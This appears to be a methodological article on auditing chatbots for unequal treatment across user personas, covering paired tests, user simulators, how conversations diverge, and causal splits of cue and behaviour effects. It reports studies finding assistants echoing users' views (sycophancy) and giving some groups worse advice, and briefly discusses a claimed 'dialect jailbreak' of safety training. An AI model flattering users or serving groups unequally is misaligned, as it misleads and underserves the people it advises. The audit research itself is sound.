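# Comparing conversations that diverge between user personas in audits of chatbots

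## How a persona audit works and why paired conversations come apart

An audit of differential treatment checks whether a service treats people differently because of who they are or appear to be. The method is older than chatbots. Housing researchers send two testers, or two letters, to the same landlord with the same request and the same finances, and vary only a sign of race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reviews the American audits of Galster (1990), who found that discrimination against Black renters mostly took the form of fewer available flats and less information, and less often outright refusal. Any discrimination by chatbots is likely to take a similar form, since they rarely refuse an ordinary request for advice. An auditor who counts only refusals will usually find nothing, so the audit has to examine the content of the advice.

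A persona audit applies the method to the assistant, the chatbot under audit. The auditor writes two personas, each describing a user's identity, background, manner and needs, gives both the same problem, and compares how the assistant serves them. The assistant can infer who the user is only from an identity cue, such as a name, a stated attribute, a dialect or a voice. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change an audit's conclusions.

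### The single-message paired test

The simplest audit uses one message per persona. The auditor puts a short description of the user before a request, changes one descriptor and compares the replies. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this with factual questions and got less accurate and less truthful answers when the profile described a user with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

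Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, ran a larger version with eight identities. They put 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both 2024 models. Each request began with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", which varied by age (younger or older), gender (male or female) and nationality (US-born or immigrant). They kept everything else fixed, including an instruction that set the reply's structure and limited it to roughly 120 to 150 words. They took one reply per model for each of the 240 combinations of request and identity, checked it for refusal, and measured its tone, mostly with word lists. The hedging list has 18 markers of uncertainty, such as "might" and "it depends". To compare any two identities, they subtracted one score from the other within each request and tested whether one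 identity tended to score higher across the 30 requests.

Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women. The difference was 0.33 hedging markers per 100 words for US-born younger men (p = 0.012) and 0.37 for younger immigrant men (p = 0.033), or about one extra "might" or "could" in every two replies of about 150 words. Llama showed no clear pattern in hedging, but its replies to older immigrant women had a less positive tone than its replies to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

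These results are weaker than they look. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so four measures and two models give 224 comparisons. Even if identity made no difference, about 11 of these would fall below the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for this, tabulated only the largest gaps, and call their findings hypothesis-generating. The design is sounder than the evidence it produced. Both replies in a pair answer the same request, so a difference between them can come only from the identity sentence or from the randomness in how a language model picks its words.

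### Why auditors moved to whole conversations

The first reply often does not determine what help the user ends up getting. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) records a question to which the assistant, in all three runs, responded with emotional support and left practical guidance for a later reply, if the user asked again. That reply would score poorly on a single-message test, but whether the user ends up badly served depends on the second message, which such a test does not include.

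Equal first replies can also hide unequal treatment. In *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that take speech as input, so the speaker's voice was the cue. They selected decisions, for example on a job interview, where the first answer was "no" for every group, and then pushed back over four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed its answer in 88% of cases with an older man's voice, 71% with a young man's and 69% with a young woman's. For GLM-4-Voice, the figures were 95%, 91% and 84%. The exact ranking is uncertain because they give no margins of error and no results for older women, but a test that stopped at the first reply could not have found a gap of this kind.

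Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce a biased reply. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) looked for stereotypes in what assistants write rather than differences in how they treat users, but the same arithmetic applies. Llama 3.1 8B gave a biased answer to 4.17% of single direct questions. When a simulated user held five-turn conversations with it, 18.75% contained at least one biased reply, averaged over two sets of instructions for the user. Five independent replies, each with a 4.17% chance of bias, would give 1 − (1 − 0.0417)⁵, or about 19%, and Hida and colleagues saw no steady rise from turn to turn. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that conversation makes the model more biased. In ten-turn conversations, a further 8 to 11%, depending on the model, showed their first biased reply after turn five.

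A single message can also reveal some behaviour without following it up. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients that were identical except for the names. In one condition, the model could request one more piece of information before it decided. They recorded whether it did but did not answer the request, so the test can show whether the model questions some people more than others, but not what the answer would have changed.

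### The simulation loop

An auditor cannot write out a whole conversation in advance, because the user's second message has to fit the assistant's first reply. So a second language model, the user simulator, plays the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a large audit of this type, with 20 assistants and 806 tasks in six fields, from health to travel. Its procedure is roughly as follows.

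1. The auditor writes a persona card and a list of facts the user knows. The simulator receives both but not the scoring criteria. The assistant never sees the card.
2. An opening message states the problem. It may be the same for every persona or come from the simulator in character.
3. The assistant replies.
4. The simulator reads the conversation so far and writes the next user message, which may ask something, disclose a fact or state a preference. The rule by which it chooses, set by its instructions, is the simulator policy.
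5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulated user leaves or the conversation reaches a turn limit.
6. A judge, often a third language model, scores the result.

Audits differ in how they simulate users and when conversations end. The simulator in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) drafts a private plan before each message and has at most six turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) allows ten turns and repeats every combination of user profile and chatbot three times. In *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of mental health chatbots, the simulated users are told to leave once they expect nothing more useful, and many seem frustrated when they do.

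The stopping rule can change the score. In the finance tasks of Deng and colleagues, a neutral user with no persona card left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for users with a persona. Conversations with persona users scored 1.9 points higher on a 100-point scale. Most of that gain came from criteria that an assistant could satisfy in any reply, so users who stayed longer gave it more chances to satisfy them.

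### A tenant and a withheld deposit

An invented example shows how two conversations can diverge. A tenant wants to know how to recover a deposit that the landlord has kept. Persona A is a retired schoolteacher who likes to give full answers. Persona B is a warehouse worker who immigrated two years ago and writes briefly. Both have the same facts. Each moved out six weeks ago, has received neither money nor a list of damage, and has dated photographs of the empty flat. Each had a written lease that ran out a year ago and stayed on from month to month. Suppose the law requires landlords to return a deposit or justify keeping it within 30 days. A judge scores the final advice from 0 to 10, with high marks for advice that points out the missed deadline, uses the photographs, and explains how to demand the money and where to file a claim.

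In the first turn, both personas write one sentence about themselves and then send the same request. The assistant gives both some general advice, then ends by asking the teacher whether there are photographs of the flat and the warehouse worker whether the lease is still in force.

In the second turn, the teacher mentions the photographs and volunteers the date of moving out. The warehouse worker answers the question by saying that the lease ran out and there was no new one. Now that it has evidence and a date from the teacher, the assistant tells the teacher that the landlord has missed the deadline and offers to draft a letter. The warehouse worker's answer looks like a legal complication, so the assistant explains how a month-to-month tenancy works and asks how the rent was paid.

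By the third turn, the two conversations are about different things. The teacher accepts the offer and receives a letter, with instructions for going to small claims court if the landlord ignores it. The warehouse worker says the rent was paid by bank transfer, is advised to collect bank statements and call a tenants' association, and leaves. The judge gives the first conversation a 9 and the second a 5. Each reply in the second conversation was reasonable given the message before it, but the chatbot never asked about the photographs, which were on the warehouse worker's list of facts.

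### Three sources of a final difference

The four points may come from the assistant's reaction to the cue. The mention of immigration may have prompted the question about the lease, and may also have tilted the later advice towards a referral and away from a letter. Wu and colleagues' voice experiment isolates a similar effect, since the speakers made the same requests and met the same kind of pushback on their behalf.

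The differences may also come from the user's own behaviour. The teacher volunteered a date that the warehouse worker withheld, and the warehouse worker left the conversation early. In the health tasks of Deng and colleagues, all 20 assistants gave a more complete consultation to an informed, forthcoming patient than to a private, hurried one, by 7.08 points on average. The assistants also learned more of the medical facts from the forthcoming patient, by 15.93 points. In one case, the forthcoming patient volunteered blood tests and scans that the other never mentioned, and the score was 90 rather than 55. Deng and colleagues therefore warn that their comparisons do not isolate the causal effect of any single trait.

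How users argue can affect an assistant's answers even when their stated position stays the same. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), simulated users took a side on 38 contested topics over five turns. In one condition, they kept asking for the assistant's opinion. In the other, they argued their side and never asked. The 13 assistants echoed whichever side the user took on a median of 50% of topics in the first condition and 79% in the second.

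The difference may also be due to chance. Suppose the assistant opens with the question about photographs 70% of the time and the question about the lease 30% of the time, whoever is writing. Two conversations will then begin with different questions in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the persona has no effect. This chance variation can easily be larger than the effect an auditor is looking for. In the hiring decisions where Morla and colleagues detected an effect of the applicant's name, it was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated calls with the same input.

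A little notation keeps these apart. Write c for the identity cue, p for the simulator policy, h for the history (all user and assistant messages so far, leaving out the cue) and Y for the outcome, here the score of the final advice. With M for the assistant and "∼" for a random draw, the loop is

next user message ∼ p(h)

next reply ∼ M(h, c)

and Y is a score computed from h once the conversation has stopped. Hida and colleagues write their loop in nearly the same form, without a cue. The separation of c from p has a precedent in audits of recommendation feeds, where *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) decouples the user's attributes from the user's behaviour and treats the language model as a fixed behavioural policy.

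In the single-message test, h is the same request for both personas and p never acts, so the replies can differ only because of c and the random draw. In a conversation, the persona usually changes both c and p. Even if both personas have the same p, a policy that reacts to replies will write different messages as soon as the replies differ. From the second turn on, the assistant is answering two different histories, each shaped partly by its own earlier replies. The teacher and the warehouse worker began as a matched pair, but their conversations may no longer be matched, and the difference of four points in Y mixes the effects of the cue, the policy and the random draw.

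## What changes when the persona changes

The teacher and the warehouse worker in the tenant example differ in more than an identity label. To find the cause of a difference in the advice they get, an auditor has to know what each persona contains and how each part of it reaches the assistant.

### The components of a persona

A persona card usually combines six components. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar breakdown to compare simulated users with real ones, with separate measures for the personal details users disclose, their knowledge, the feedback they give and the form of their messages.

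| Component | In the tenant example | How it reaches the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "I immigrated two years ago" | Directly, if it appears in a message or in stored information about the user |
| Way of writing | Short messages, dialect, spelling mistakes | Directly, in every message |
| Knowledge | Knowing that landlords have a deadline | Through the user's questions and vocabulary |
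| Topics | Earlier questions about finding a job | Through the history, including past conversations if the assistant keeps them |
| Willingness to disclose | Volunteering the date of moving out | Through which facts appear, and when |
| Reactions to the assistant | Leaving after a vague answer | Through the user's later messages, or their absence |

The identity label is part of the cue c, while knowledge, disclosure and reactions are part of the simulator policy p. Way of writing and topics are part of both, because the assistant can infer a group from them and they also change what it has to answer. The label can also affect p, because the simulator reads it on the card and may write differently as a result, whether or not the assistant sees it.

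### Four cues for the same group

Auditors often pick one cue and treat the result as the effect of the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tests that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. The researchers chose questions about healthcare, salaries and the law whose correct answers do not depend on the user's race or gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer with yes, no or a number. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or White, male or female, in four ways:

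- a first name, in a line of stored information about the user;
- an explicit descriptor in the same place, such as "User is a Black male";
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group;
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue, then correlated these shifts between different cues for the same group. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues move the same answers in the same proportions. Names from three separate lists correlated at 0.99, although the lists hardly overlapped. Names and explicit descriptors correlated at 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

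The shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same group under different cues. Some of this difference probably comes from the format, since a line of stored information may change an answer whatever name it contains. The gaps between groups are more informative. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and subject, Black users had the higher outcome under one cue and White users had it under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The gender gap also reversed in 8 of 9. An auditor who relied on a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure inconsistency between cues rather than error.

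The results were inconsistent partly because the models often did not recognise the user's group. When the researchers asked them to infer the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time from an explicit descriptor. They did so only 14.5% and 9.7% of the time, respectively, from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. The cues also changed the prompt's reading level, which AAVE lowered and earlier conversations raised. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

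### Dialect against declared identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared two of these cues in a factorial design, which pairs every group with both cues. They collected over 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, which had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In the explicit version, the user first said he was a Black, Singaporean or White man who works as a sales executive. In the implicit version, he said nothing about himself, and the instruction was in AAVE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The sentence openings were the same in every condition.

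Gemma was the only model that declined. When users stated their identity, it declined 7.5 percentage points more often for Black users than for White users. When users wrote in AAVE instead, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that using the dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

The counts support a narrower reading, in which most of the "jailbreak" comes from dropping the declared identity. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 97.8% were soft, such as a request to provide the full prompt. The declared Black identity drew 630 soft refusals, and the other two declarations together drew 848. Without a declaration, AAVE drew 116 and standard English drew 95, so AAVE users fared no better than anonymous users of standard English. Singlish drew only 16, but the AAVE and Singlish instructions also contained a plea for help that the standard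 one lacked, so the difference can't be attributed to dialect alone.

The tone of the answers also depended on the cue. Haq and Saldías scored each answer with a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to portray its subject negatively, then subtracted the score of the Wikipedia original. Singaporean users got slightly less negative answers than White users when they declared their identity (by 0.008) and slightly more negative ones when they wrote in Singlish (by 0.016). The differences are small, but auditors who tested only declarations would have found the opposite of those who tested only dialect. Haq and Saldías did not test a declaration together with the matching dialect, although a simulated user who follows a persona card may well produce both.

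### Topics as proxies for groups

Users from different groups also tend to talk about different things. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed real conversations before 250 questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics. The conversations came from two collections, one of 8,011 and one of 26,521, whose participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. Three models answered the questions with randomness in word choice turned off.

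Where the models' salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the most distant groups were $342 apart on average. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The first figure is an average and the second is a maximum, so another analysis is more informative. It measured the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations for the two users in each pair.

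| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of topic added $173 to $194 to the difference, while a change of group added $4 to $25. Topic can still contribute to differences between groups. For example, conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, and younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to a statistical model of the answers, the influence of demographic attributes fell by only about 15%, which suggests that topic explains only a small part of the differences between groups.

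A simulator that chooses the topics can distort a persona audit. If it has the younger of two personas mention a job search in passing, the assistant may suggest a lower salary for a reason that has little to do with age. The auditor would then record an age gap, but its size would depend on how often the simulator brings up job searches, which may differ from how often young people do.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

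Simulated users tend to tell the assistant too much. Liu and colleagues gave seven simulators the same tasks that real users had pursued in about 1,000 conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when its instructions described it only as a human user, and 2,102 when it had a persona suited to the task. The simulated users also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, and gave much more positive feedback. A simulated user with a persona card can therefore reveal more identity cues than a real user would, and may accept a poor answer too readily.

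Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, measured how closely simulators follow their instructions. They had a language model write a profile of each real user from that user's own conversation, then prompted a simulator with the profile. A judge model scored how well the simulated and real users' messages matched the profiles. The simulator scored 0.90 and the real users 0.72, so the simulator fitted the profiles better than the people they described. A second judge model gave the same pattern. In an audit, this exaggeration can make a mild difference between two groups look sharp.

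A simulator can also match people on average but misrepresent individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person from a detailed profile. Across all participants, GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order as the participants did. But its rankings for individuals hardly matched theirs, with an average rank correlation of 0.11 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.57 between participants' own ratings and rankings. The simulated users also raised different topics and resembled one another more than the real ones did. Audits of groups fall between the population and individual levels, so a good match for the whole population does not guarantee a good match for each group.

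### When the simulator plays one group worse

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for real people from different groups. Real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked GPT-4o, acting as an online shop's customer-service agent, to exchange goods or change orders. GPT-4o also played the customers in simulated versions of these conversations. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The study then compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated users at each level of task difficulty. These rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of AAVE.

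The simulator in this experiment had no persona, so the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated conversations. The figures therefore measure which group the default simulator resembles, not how well a model plays an AAVE speaker. The default was also unusually polite. It used words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for real users. When the researchers told it to use such words sparingly, the discrepancy shrank by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and grew by 2.4 for speakers of standard English. One line in the simulator's instructions can make it represent one group better and the other worse.

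If a simulator plays some personas less accurately than others, an audit can find a gap that real users wouldn't experience. Suppose 60% of real teachers and 60% of real warehouse workers mention their photographs, and the assistant treats both groups identically. Its advice is worth 9 points when the user mentions the photographs and 5 when they don't, so both groups average 7.4. Now suppose the simulator plays teachers correctly but makes warehouse workers so terse that only 20% mention the photographs. The simulated warehouse workers average 5.8, and the audit reports a gap of 1.6 points.

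In general, write e for the simulator's error for a group, meaning the average simulated score minus the average real score. Then

simulated gap = real gap + (e for group A − e for group B)

If the simulator makes both groups too forthcoming by the same number of points, the errors cancel out. Otherwise, the difference between the errors looks exactly like unequal treatment, and it can hide a real gap of the opposite sign. Running more conversations makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

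Another test by Seshadri and colleagues provides real numbers for this formula. They told the simulator that it had an Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian name and came from a large city in that country. The agent succeeded in 55.6% of tasks with simulated Indian users and 47.8% with simulated Nigerian users, a gap of 7.8 points. With real users, the rates were 46.2% and 43.7%, a gap of 2.5 points, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator's error was 9.4 points for India and 4.1 for Nigeria, which accounts for the extra 5.3 points in the simulated gap. With about 40 real participants per country and five simulated runs, this excess could be due to chance. An auditor without the human data could not have detected it.

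### Look-ahead bias in persona labels

Some persona labels describe how a conversation turned out, which causes a different problem. Suppose an annotator reads old conversations to the end and labels each user, for example as "frustrated", and a researcher then trains a simulator to write like users with that label. Many of those users may have been frustrated because the old assistant answered badly. The label reflects how the old conversation went, but the simulator receives it before the first message, so it writes like a frustrated user even if the new assistant answers perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias.

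One example is a shopping assistant that recommended a good item half the time and a poor one half the time. Users bought the good item in 80% of cases and the poor one in 20%, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the good item, and real users would buy in 80% of conversations. But a simulator given the label "buys" or "does not buy" at the old rate still buys in only 50%, so the simulated purchase rate does not reflect the improvement.

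By the same arithmetic, an audit can attribute an old assistant's discrimination to a new one. Suppose the old assistant recommended the good item to 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Group A would have made a purchase in 62% of conversations, and group B in 38%. If the new assistant recommends the good item to everyone, real users in both groups would buy 80% of the time. Simulated users with labels from the old records would still show a gap of 24 points, and the auditor would blame the new assistant for it.

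The bias also shows up in measurements. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with several shoe-shopping assistants, then tested them on assistants that were not in the training data. With a very terse assistant, the standard simulator's rate of negative sentiment was 26.8%, compared with 11.9% for real users. The rate was 18.2% for a simulator that updated its state each turn using only what had happened so far, and 12.2% when that simulator also had the assistant's instructions.

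Their proof covers simulators trained on such labels. Most auditors prompt an off-the-shelf model instead, but describing the user as "frustrated" on the persona card creates a similar defect, because it settles the user's reaction before the assistant has replied. Auditors can fix this by describing traits that exist before the conversation and rules for reacting to what happens in it. For example, "ends up frustrated and leaves" could become "has little patience, and leaves after two replies that do not give a next step", so that the assistant can keep the user by answering well.

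An auditor can check whether a simulator reacts in this way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a measure for software tasks called outcome sensitivity. It takes replies that were followed by an error message and compares how often real and simulated users report the problem, change their request or carry on. In conversations about advice, the auditor could insert a clearly unhelpful reply and see whether the simulated user objects more often than after a good one.

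### Is dialect a cue or a behaviour?

Dialect can be either, depending on what the auditor holds fixed. If the auditor translates a request into AAVE without changing its content, dialect works as a cue. Even then, the assistant may be responding to the wording rather than to the group. In the comparison of four cues, OLMo2 never inferred that a writer of AAVE was Black, yet it had the largest gaps between dialects of the three models. Its outcomes for AAVE ranged from 8% below to 8% above those for standard English, depending on the subject.

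OLMo2's results support the claim that it answers AAVE differently, but not that it treats users differently because it infers that they are Black. Worse advice could also come from the grammar itself. The cause matters for the auditor's conclusion, though it makes no difference to an AAVE speaker who gets the worse advice.

In a free-running conversation, the simulator writes every message in the dialect, but it may also ask fewer questions, leave out a date or sound more casual than the other persona. Those changes are behaviour and belong to the simulator policy. Dialect and behaviour were also mixed in the online-shop experiment, where real AAVE speakers wrote their own messages. Their lower success rate of 39.4% reflects both their dialect and anything else they did differently. An auditor who wants to treat dialect as a cue has to check that both versions of each message contain the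 same facts and request.

### Is low knowledge part of the persona?

"Knowledge" on a persona card can mean facts about the case or knowledge of the subject. Facts about the case, such as whether photographs exist, belong to the task, so both personas need the same ones. Knowledge of the subject, such as the 30-day deadline for returning a deposit, is a trait of the user. It affects which questions the user can ask and can change what a good answer is, since a novice needs more explanation.

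An audit works best if it varies subject knowledge separately from identity. Suppose it compares a teacher who knows about the deadline with a warehouse worker who doesn't, and finds scores of 9 and 5. With only that pair, the audit would attribute the whole four-point gap to identity. Now suppose it adds an uninformed teacher, who gets 6, and an informed warehouse worker, who gets 8. The warehouse worker scores one point lower than the teacher at either level of knowledge, and not knowing about the deadline lowers either persona's score by three.

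Ignorance is also hard to simulate. The model that plays the novice learned a good deal of tenancy law in training, and may ask about a deadline that a real novice would not know exists. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* includes a check in which a judge model lists the key pieces of information in a conversation and attributes each to the user or the assistant. If simulated novices supply a larger share than real ones, the simulator is providing information that a real novice would need from the assistant.

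Real groups may differ in what they know, and an auditor may want to include that difference. If 80% of teachers and 40% of warehouse workers knew about the deadline, the scores above would average 8.4 and 6.2, a gap of 2.2 points. But those percentages have to come from data on real tenants. If the auditor assumes that warehouse workers know less, or lets the simulator's output determine what each persona knows, the audit will measure the effect of a stereotype.

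## What "the effect of the persona" can mean once conversations diverge

The teacher and the warehouse worker scored four points apart in a single pair of conversations. If the auditor repeats both conversations several hundred times and the average scores are 8.0 for the teacher and 6.0 for the warehouse worker, chance no longer explains the gap, but the auditor still has to decide which change it is the effect of. Changing the whole persona, changing only the identity cue, and changing the cue before a single reply are different interventions whose effects can differ in size.

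### Potential outcomes and three effects

Statisticians define an effect as a difference between potential outcomes, which are the results that would follow under each condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Someone with a headache has one potential outcome with aspirin and another without it, and the effect of the aspirin is the difference. Nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it, so one outcome is always unknown.

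In a persona audit, the conditions are the cue c and the simulator policy p. The same conditions can produce many different conversations by chance, so Y(c, p) denotes the average score over all of them. If a is the teacher and b is the warehouse worker, Y(a, a) is 8.0 and Y(b, b) is 6.0. The notation also covers combinations that neither persona card describes, such as Y(b, a), the average score of a user who has the warehouse worker's cue but writes and reacts like the teacher. An auditor can simulate such a user as easily as any other, even if they never meet one.

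Three quantities could then count as the effect of the persona.

- The total effect of the persona is Y(a, a) − Y(b, b). Both conversations run freely, and the cue and the policy both change.
- The total effect of the cue is Y(a, p) − Y(b, p). Both conversations run freely, but the same policy p writes the user's messages in both and has no access to the cue.
- The fixed-history effect is the difference between the assistant's next replies to one and the same history h, with cue a and with cue b. If s scores a single reply, for example 1 if it asks about the photographs and 0 if it doesn't, the effect is the average of s(M(h, a)) minus the average of s(M(h, b)).

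In the tenant example, both personas introduce themselves in the opening message, so a simulator that rereads the conversation would see the cue. To keep the simulator blind to it, the auditor can delete the introduction from the simulator's copy or put the cue in stored information that only the assistant receives.

The total effect of the cue extends what ordinary audit studies measure. According to *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), such studies change the information a decision-maker receives about a person, not the person's real attributes. In one example, researchers showed neonatologists a description of a woman about to give birth and randomised the race and socioeconomic status it stated. A persona audit can do the same over a whole conversation, with the assistant as the decision-maker.

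### When divergence is a confounder

A confounder influences both the condition under study and the outcome, and so produces a difference that the condition did not cause. When two conversations diverge, whether the user's later messages are a confounder depends on which effect the auditor wants to measure. They resemble one because they differ between the personas and affect the score, but they are arguably not one if the auditor wants the total effect of the cue.

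1. Before the assistant's first reply, the two conversations are alike. The task, the facts and the simulator policy are the same, and the auditor chose the cue, so nothing about the user determined it.
2. The simulator reads only the history. After any given history, it is equally likely to write a given message under either cue.
3. The first systematic difference, meaning one that would survive averaging over many runs, must therefore appear in a reply from the assistant.
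4. That reply depends only on the history and the cue. The histories are still alike, so the cue must have caused the difference.
5. Later user messages differ because they respond to different replies. Each systematic difference between them goes back to an earlier reaction of the assistant to the cue.

When the same policy writes both users' messages, the divergence is part of the persona's effect. Suppose the policy gives brief, literal answers, and the assistant asks one user about photographs and the other about the lease. The users' replies differ only because the assistant asked different questions. An auditor who corrected for that difference would remove some of the harm that the audit was meant to measure.

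Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument because the assistant may reveal the cue to the simulator, for example by writing "as a recent immigrant, you may not know that...". The argument still holds formally, since the simulator's rule has not changed. But a simulator whose card doesn't mention immigration may reply that there must be some mistake, which a real immigrant would not do. This reaction to the blinding then enters the estimate, so the auditor needs to search the transcripts for it.

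Step 2 fails for the total effect of the persona. Even if the assistant sends both users the same first reply, the teacher volunteers the date of moving out and the warehouse worker does not. The assistant then has a good reason to answer them differently, and from that turn on the two histories differ because of both the users and the assistant. The two-point gap is still a causal effect of replacing one whole persona with the other. The user's behaviour is a confounder only if the auditor interprets that gap as the assistant's reaction to the cue.

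### Splitting a gap of two points

The auditor can run all four combinations of cue and policy to find out how much of the gap comes from the cue. Suppose these are the average scores:

| | Teacher's policy | Warehouse worker's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's cue | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse worker's cue | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The total effect of the persona is 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0 points. Starting from the teacher, the auditor can change the cue first, which lowers the score by 0.5 (8.0 to 7.5), and then the policy, which lowers it by 1.5 (7.5 to 6.0). If the auditor changes the policy first, the score falls by 1.0 (8.0 to 7.0), and changing the cue then lowers it by another 1.0 (7.0 to 6.0). So the cue accounts for a quarter of the gap in the first order and half in the second.

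Both calculations are correct. They differ because the cue lowers the average by 0.5 points with one policy and by 1.0 with the other, which statisticians call an interaction. A plausible cause is that the teacher volunteers most of the facts, so a poor first question does little damage, while the warehouse worker answers only what the assistant asks, so the same question can leave the photographs out entirely. Changing only the cue lowers the average by 0.5 points and changing only the policy lowers it by 1.0, but changing both lowers it by 2.0. Each calculation assigns the extra 0.5 to whichever change comes second. An auditor could split it evenly and report 0.75 for the cue and 1.25 for behaviour, but that split is only a convention, and reporting the four averages is more informative.

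The same ambiguity arises in mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces one solution to Robins and Greenland, who in 1992 defined a "pure direct effect" as the effect of changing the treatment while keeping the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the change. The rest of the effect, including any interaction between the treatment and the intermediate variable, is the "total indirect effect".

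The cue-by-policy design more closely resembles separable effects, which split the treatment itself into components. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) applies the idea to unfair tests and illustrates it with a cigarette, whose nicotine may affect health differently from its other ingredients. In the notation of *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Y(n = 0, o = 1) is the outcome with the other ingredients but no nicotine. Researchers could in principle make and test such a cigarette, but they often cannot say what it would mean to intervene on the intermediate variable. In an audit, the persona corresponds to the cigarette, and the cue and the policy correspond to its ingredients. The auditor sets each one and then lets the conversation unfold.

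The split makes sense only if giving both components the same value produces the same outcome as the original, undivided treatment, a condition that *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) states for medical treatments. An auditor can check this. Suppose a simulator with the warehouse worker's full card, including the identity label, averages 5.5, while the reassembled version with a separate cue and a blind policy averages 6.0. The simulator has then been using the label to decide how an immigrant writes, and half a point of the original gap comes from its assumptions about immigrants.

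Even a clean split of the effect does not reveal the mechanism. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, where the quality of the artificial knee and that of the surgeon are clearly separate components. Both are likely to affect how fast the patient walks afterwards, so separating them does not isolate the part of the benefit that comes through walking speed. Similarly, the four averages can show that the cue lowers the outcome by between 0.5 and 1.0 points, but not whether it does so through worse questions, a colder tone or an earlier exit by the user.

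### Why single-turn effects do not add up to the total

A fixed-history effect concerns one reply, and an auditor might hope to find the total effect over a conversation by adding these effects up. Suppose the tenant's letter requires answers to four questions, and the simulated user volunteers no information. At each turn, given the same history, the assistant asks the needed question with probability 0.90 for persona A and 0.85 for persona B, so the fixed-history effect is five percentage points at every turn.

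If the four turns are independent, the assistant asks all four questions in 0.90⁴ = 65.6% of conversations with A and 0.85⁴ = 52.2% with B. The gap is 13.4 points, compared with 5 points for a single turn and 20 points for the sum of the four single-turn gaps.

How the turns combine depends on the outcome. If the score is the number of needed questions, A averages 3.6 and B 3.4, and the difference of 0.2 is four times 0.05. If any one of the four questions would be enough, the rates are 99.99% and 99.95%, and the gap almost disappears. A five-point effect per turn can therefore be serious or trivial, and the auditor cannot tell which without knowing what the user needs from the whole conversation.

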